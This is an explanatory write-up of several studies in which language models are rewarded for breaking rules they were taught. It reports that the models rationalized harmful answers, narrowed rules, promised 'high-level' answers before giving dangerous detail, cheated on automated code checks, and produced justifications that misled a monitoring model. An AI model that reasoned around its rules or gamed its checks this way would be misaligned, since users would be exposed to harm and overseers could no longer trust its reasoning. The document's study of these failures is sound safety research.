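| The risky option in a gamble | The safe option |
| A smaller payoff now | A larger payoff later |
| A larger payoff later | A smaller payoff now |

The first setting used 300 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. In the gambles, the safe option guarantees a middling outcome, while the risky one may turn out better or worse. The last four settings have little to do with safety and come in opposite pairs, so a result that appears in all five settings is unlikely to come from something peculiar to harmful requests or from a preference the model had at the start.

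In each of ten training rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to every prompt and learned from the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Howe and Carroll did not directly reward or penalize the reasoning, except to penalize bad formatting.

In all five settings, the models followed the constitution less as training went on, and their reasoning became more strained. One model rewarded for complying with harmful requests reasoned that writing a racist essay would be good for society because it would anger people and lead them to combat racism. A model that should have chosen the larger, later payoff took the immediate one, reasoning that it might not need the money in a year. The essay example comes close to harm-reduction rationalization, since the model described the essay as offensive but justified writing it as good overall.

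### Scoring the excuses

To measure this, Howe and Carroll had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, read the constitution, the user's prompt and the reasoning. It scored the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), looking for signs such as logical jumps and vague statements. The scale measures how much the reasoning leans towards a conclusion fixed in advance, so a chain of thought can score a 5 and still be an honest record of how the model reached its answer.

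One of the two researchers then rated 50 responses on the same scale without relying on Gemini. The two raters gave the same score in 27 cases and came within one point of each other in 46. When the researchers reduced the scale to two categories, with 1 and 2 as genuine and 3 to 5 as motivated, Cohen's kappa was 0.80. (Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect.)

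That is good agreement for such a subjective judgment, but all 50 responses came from one round of one setting, in which the constitution asked for the later payoff. A weak excuse for taking money early is probably easier to spot than one for answering a dangerous question. Howe and Carroll also ran each experiment only once, and their charts of the growth in motivated reasoning have no error bars.

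Motivated reasoning clearly rose in every setting. But fully genuine reasoning declined at about the same rate as obedience to the constitution, so the models may have made more excuses simply because they broke more rules, without each violation becoming more likely to come with an excuse.

The prompt makes this hard to settle. Howe and Carroll told the model to go through the constitution step by step, and a model that does this and then breaks a principle almost has to misread it somewhere. In the four settings unrelated to harm, they also asked the model what it thought the right answer was before it turned to the constitution, which encourages justification after the fact. They also tried a stricter prompt without that opening question. With it, the models obeyed more often, but motivated reasoning still grew with training in most settings, though less smoothly.

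The experiment is good evidence that a reward can determine a model's conclusion and that the model will then interpret a rule to fit it. It can't show how often a model would bring up a rule unprompted to explain it away. Such reasoning can also mislead a small monitoring model, which sometimes approved a violation after reading the justification, even though it had caught the same violation when it saw only the answer.

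### The rule first, then the reward

Khursheed and colleagues reversed the order by first training gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution and then rewarding it for breaking one of the rules. The constitution was no longer in the prompt at test time, so any rule that appeared in the model's reasoning came from memory. This is much closer to GPT-5's situation, because OpenAI also removes the policy text once the model has learned it.

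The constitution had five rules. Three told the model to avoid serious harm, be honest, and never game an evaluation. The other two told it to favour America and to prefer six particular cheeses. These two rules served as a check on the training, because the original gpt-oss-20b had neither preference. After training, the models almost always picked the American company and the listed cheese.

Training on the constitution took three stages. The model first trained on synthetic documents about an assistant that follows the rules. It then learned to imitate answers that gpt-oss-20b had written with the constitution in context, a method similar to deliberative alignment. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which a judge scored the model's final answers against the constitution without seeing its reasoning.

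The harm rule was closer to OpenAI's current approach than to a plain rule to refuse. Whether a response broke the rule depended on what the response would enable, however the user had worded the request. The rule also required the model to decline the harmful part of a request openly and help with the rest.

Khursheed and colleagues then rewrote a set of harmful requests in one format. They rewarded the model for answering these in full and penalized it for answering the same requests in their original wording. To measure the effect, they put the 313 StrongREJECT requests, which they had not used in training, into the same format. A language model rated the answers, and a request counted towards the harmful total if its answers would, on average, help with at least a serious crime or harm to identifiable people.

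| Harmful answers in the rewarded format | Before | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original gpt-oss-20b | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Constitution-trained models | 1.4% or less | 60% | 85% to 91% |
| Constitution-trained models, with the constitution still rewarded on all other prompts | 1.4% or less | 16% to 32% | 65% |

Learning the constitution slowed the models down but did not stop them. The harm rule probably did not cause even the delay. Khursheed and colleagues trained another model on a constitution without that rule, and after 60 steps it gave harmful answers to 59% of the requests, about the same as the models that had learned the rule.

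They also ran a control that replaced the rewarded harmful requests with harmless ones. Harmful answers then rose only to about the original gpt-oss-20b's starting level, so the cause was the reward for harmful answers rather than further training in general.

### What the models wrote before a harmful answer

A second language model labelled the reasoning behind each harmful answer. After 120 steps, 92% of the constitution-trained models' harmful answers followed an argument that the models' rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original gpt-oss-20b after the same rewards.

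The arguments were mostly weak. One model described a shiv as "just a small weapon". On a request about using stolen credit card details without getting caught, a second model wrote that nobody would lose their life, a third that this was crime but not violence, and a fourth that the user only wanted an analysis. Each model reinterpreted the rule so that the request fell outside it.

The original gpt-oss-20b often treated the request as a routine technical exercise and answered it, as o3 did with the fireworks prompt. Only 24% of its harmful answers followed reasoning that described the request as harmful or considered whether to answer, compared with about 86% for the constitution-trained models. Among those answers, the reasoning went on to narrow the rule in 25% of cases for the original model and about 72% for the constitution-trained models. Both steps therefore occurred before roughly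 6% of all the original model's harmful answers and 62% of those from the constitution-trained models.

Those two figures measure rationalization, as defined at the start, more closely than the headline figures do, because they exclude answers where the model never asked whether the request was allowed. Asking that is still weaker than recognizing a risk. The conclusion also holds whether excuses are counted per violation or per request, because the models gave harmful answers about equally often by the end of training. The constitution-trained models justified breaking a rule on roughly 80 of every 100 requests, compared with about 31 for the original.

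In this experiment, learning rules taught models to argue around them when training rewarded breaking them. But the extra arguing didn't lead to extra harm. Models that knew the constitution were slower to start giving harmful answers, and ended up giving them about as often as models that didn't know it. The constitution mainly changed how models reached those answers. They considered the rule and explained it away, whereas the other models didn't consider any rule.

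Both models in the comparison had rules, since OpenAI had already given gpt-oss-20b its own safety training. The model sometimes cited content policy in its reasoning. The same labels for the model trained on the constitution without a harm rule would have helped. If that model's reasoning had contained just as many excuses, the cause would be a general habit of consulting rules, not knowledge of the harm rule.

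Another run suggests that the 34% is not a fixed trait of the original model. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded gpt-oss-20b for harmful answers only when the user claimed to be one of its graders. By the end of the run, 94% of its harmful answers followed reasoning that cited the grader's wish for full answers as a reason to comply. The prompt supplied this reason, whereas the constitution-trained models had to find theirs in the wording of the rule.

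The labels look dependable, since kappa was 0.88 when a model from a different developer relabelled 250 of the answers. The larger uncertainty is that the results all come from one 20-billion-parameter model, which the team trained only once on each version of the constitution.

### The promise of a high-level answer

Khursheed and colleagues also found cases where models wrote that they could comply because the answer would stay high-level, then gave answers that the judge rated as seriously harmful. This is the closest anyone has come to directly observing the suspected pattern, in which a model mentions the rule, writes that it will keep the answer general, and then gives dangerous help.

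They show how common the promise was as a hatched area in a chart but don't state a percentage. The 92% covers four other kinds of excuse, so after 120 steps at most 8% of the constitution-trained models' harmful answers can have used the promise as their only excuse. The promise could have appeared much more often alongside another excuse.

The chart also can't show how often models keep the promise, because the labelling covered only harmful answers. A model that promised an overview and gave a harmless one would not appear in it. Measuring this would require finding every chain of thought that contains a promise like "I will keep it high-level" and grading all the answers that follow.

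The reward in this experiment also worked against keeping the promise. The judge gave low marks to vague or generic answers and high marks to specific, usable ones, so a model that kept the promise would have earned less than one that made it and then gave the details anyway. Under the safe-completion reward, an answer that really is an overview can score well, so a model could learn to keep the same promise.

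### Does explaining a rule protect it?

If models interpret their rules more narrowly when rewarded for it, a developer might try to make this harder by explaining what the rules are for. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li et al., 2026) tested this by training a model on documents about its rules before the usual fine-tuning. According to Khursheed and colleagues, the study compared rules alone with the same rules plus the values behind them. The explanations reduced what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its rules to justify breaking them.

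Khursheed and colleagues found no such benefit. They wrote three versions of their constitution. One gave no reasons for its rules. Another said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and warned that "arguments for an exception, however compelling, are addressed to the wrong party". The third derived the other rules from loyalty to America. After training with the opposing reward, all three models gave harmful answers about equally often. They also argued for exceptions to the harm rule about as often and in much the same way, including the model that had been warned against such arguments.

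The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Li and colleagues measured misuse in models that had not later been rewarded for breaking the rules, while Khursheed and colleagues measured it after such training. An explanation could easily help a model resist a tempting argument, yet fail to keep it from breaking the rules after many rounds of training that reward it for doing so.

The choice of value probably matters too. According to the America-based constitution, the model should avoid harm because the world will adopt American AI only if people trust it. That reason has little direct connection to helping one person misuse a stolen card, and a model could fully accept it without understanding why card fraud is wrong. The reinforcement learning also often weakened the pro-America preference itself, which was supposed to support the other rules. An explanation based on harm to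 the victim might have been more robust. However, modest differences would have been hard to detect with only one training run per constitution.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less when its training examples included ethical reasoning as well as good behaviour. The tests used fictional scenarios that tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved in 22% of them. Training on examples in which Claude simply resisted the temptation lowered this to 15%, while training on examples in which it also reasoned about its ethics lowered it to about 3%. The reasoning was in the visible answer because the training data had no hidden chain of thought.

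Kutasov and colleagues also report that the benefits of training on documents about Claude's constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that such training lasted in earlier work because the later rewards did not favour the opposite behaviour, which would explain the seemingly contradictory result with gpt-oss-20b. Their own models support this to some extent, since the preference for the listed cheeses, which no reward opposed, mostly survived.

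A third study, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), shows that a small share of contrary training examples can make a model mostly stop following rules it had learned. The researchers had models choose crews for fictional trading ships. They first trained one model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules even when that costs money. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the fair crew was also the cheapest, so choosing by either fairness or cost gave the right answer. When fairness and cost later favoured different crews, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the second training stage with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour profit over the charter, and the figure fell to 13%.

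The two versions of the model discussed the charter equally well and endorsed it about equally often, so a developer who checked only what the model said about its principles would have noticed no difference between them.

Baines and colleagues then replaced the examples with reinforcement learning in a model that reasons before choosing. The reward never favoured profit over the charter, because the two again agreed in every training case. Even so, the model sometimes used the charter to narrow down the options, quoted it word for word, and then chose the most profitable crew. The researchers read the reasoning but didn't count excuses, so they can't say how often this happened. The result shows that a model can remember a rule perfectly and discuss it at length without the rule determining what it does.

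### How far the analogy to safe-completion training goes

These experiments directly rewarded violations. In Howe and Carroll's first setting, full compliance with a harmful request earned the top score. The judge in the gpt-oss-20b experiment was told to ignore whether the request should be answered. Under the safe-completion reward, by contrast, a model gains nothing by arguing for a serious violation if the grader recognizes the violation.

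The models in these experiments also had no honest way to score well. On the rewarded requests, a refusal received almost no reward and a cautious overview received little. Safe-completion training, by contrast, rewards permitted help, so the rates of rationalization in these experiments can't be used to estimate GPT-5's rate.

The analogy holds only where the grader passes a violation, or where the extra helpfulness of a mild one outweighs the penalty.

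The setup in the last row of the gpt-oss-20b table reasonably approximates a grader that misses violations in one format. The judge rewarded the models for following the constitution on every prompt except harmful requests in one format, where it rewarded harmful answers. Rewarding good behaviour everywhere else greatly slowed the models' learning of this exception but didn't prevent it, and after 120 steps they gave harmful answers to 65% of the requests in that format. This result suggests that if OpenAI's safety grader reliably missed dangerous content in answers written as overviews, models would learn to include such content in overviews, even if all other answers were graded correctly.

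The blind spot was very large, though, since every training step rewarded harmful answers on about a quarter of its prompts. Khursheed and colleagues call the set-up very contrived. Howe and Carroll raise the same doubt about their own work, asking what would happen if only 5% of the training data were problematic.

The trading-ship result does not answer them. Conflicting examples were enough there at 2% of the total because the other 98% gave no reason to prefer the charter to profit. OpenAI's training includes many clear cases in which only an answer that obeys the policy scores well. A small share of bad rewards should matter most where the good ones leave the rule unclear, probably in dual-use requests near the limit of what the policy allows.

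A second experiment by Khursheed and colleagues is closer to an ordinary grading mistake. They trained models on programming tasks with automatic checks that the models could pass by cheating, although the constitution prohibited gaming evaluations. They then tested the models on tasks that no honest solution could pass. The model whose constitution simply assigned its rules cheated on 52% of one set. After training on other programming tasks, where it could not tamper with the checks, it cheated on 0.5%. The model with the America-based constitution cheated on 13% and 6.4%, respectively. The training tasks differed as well as the checks, but the gap for the first model is so large that the quality of the checks probably explains much of it.

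Neither team used a penalty that grows with severity, so mild violations remain untested. The incentive to commit them would also be much weaker. In the earlier invented example, the slightly too detailed answer scored only just higher than a permitted overview. Reinforcement learning can learn from a difference that small if it is consistent, but any noise in the scores would slow the learning.

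A promise to stay high-level is also most believable in these mild cases, because the answer is nearly general. Yet the gpt-oss-20b counts would leave out most of them, because reasoning was labelled only when the answer helped with a serious crime or worse. Researchers could close both gaps by repeating the experiment with the multiplied reward, varying how much detail the safety grader allows, and labelling the reasoning that precedes every answer that breaks the rule, even slightly.
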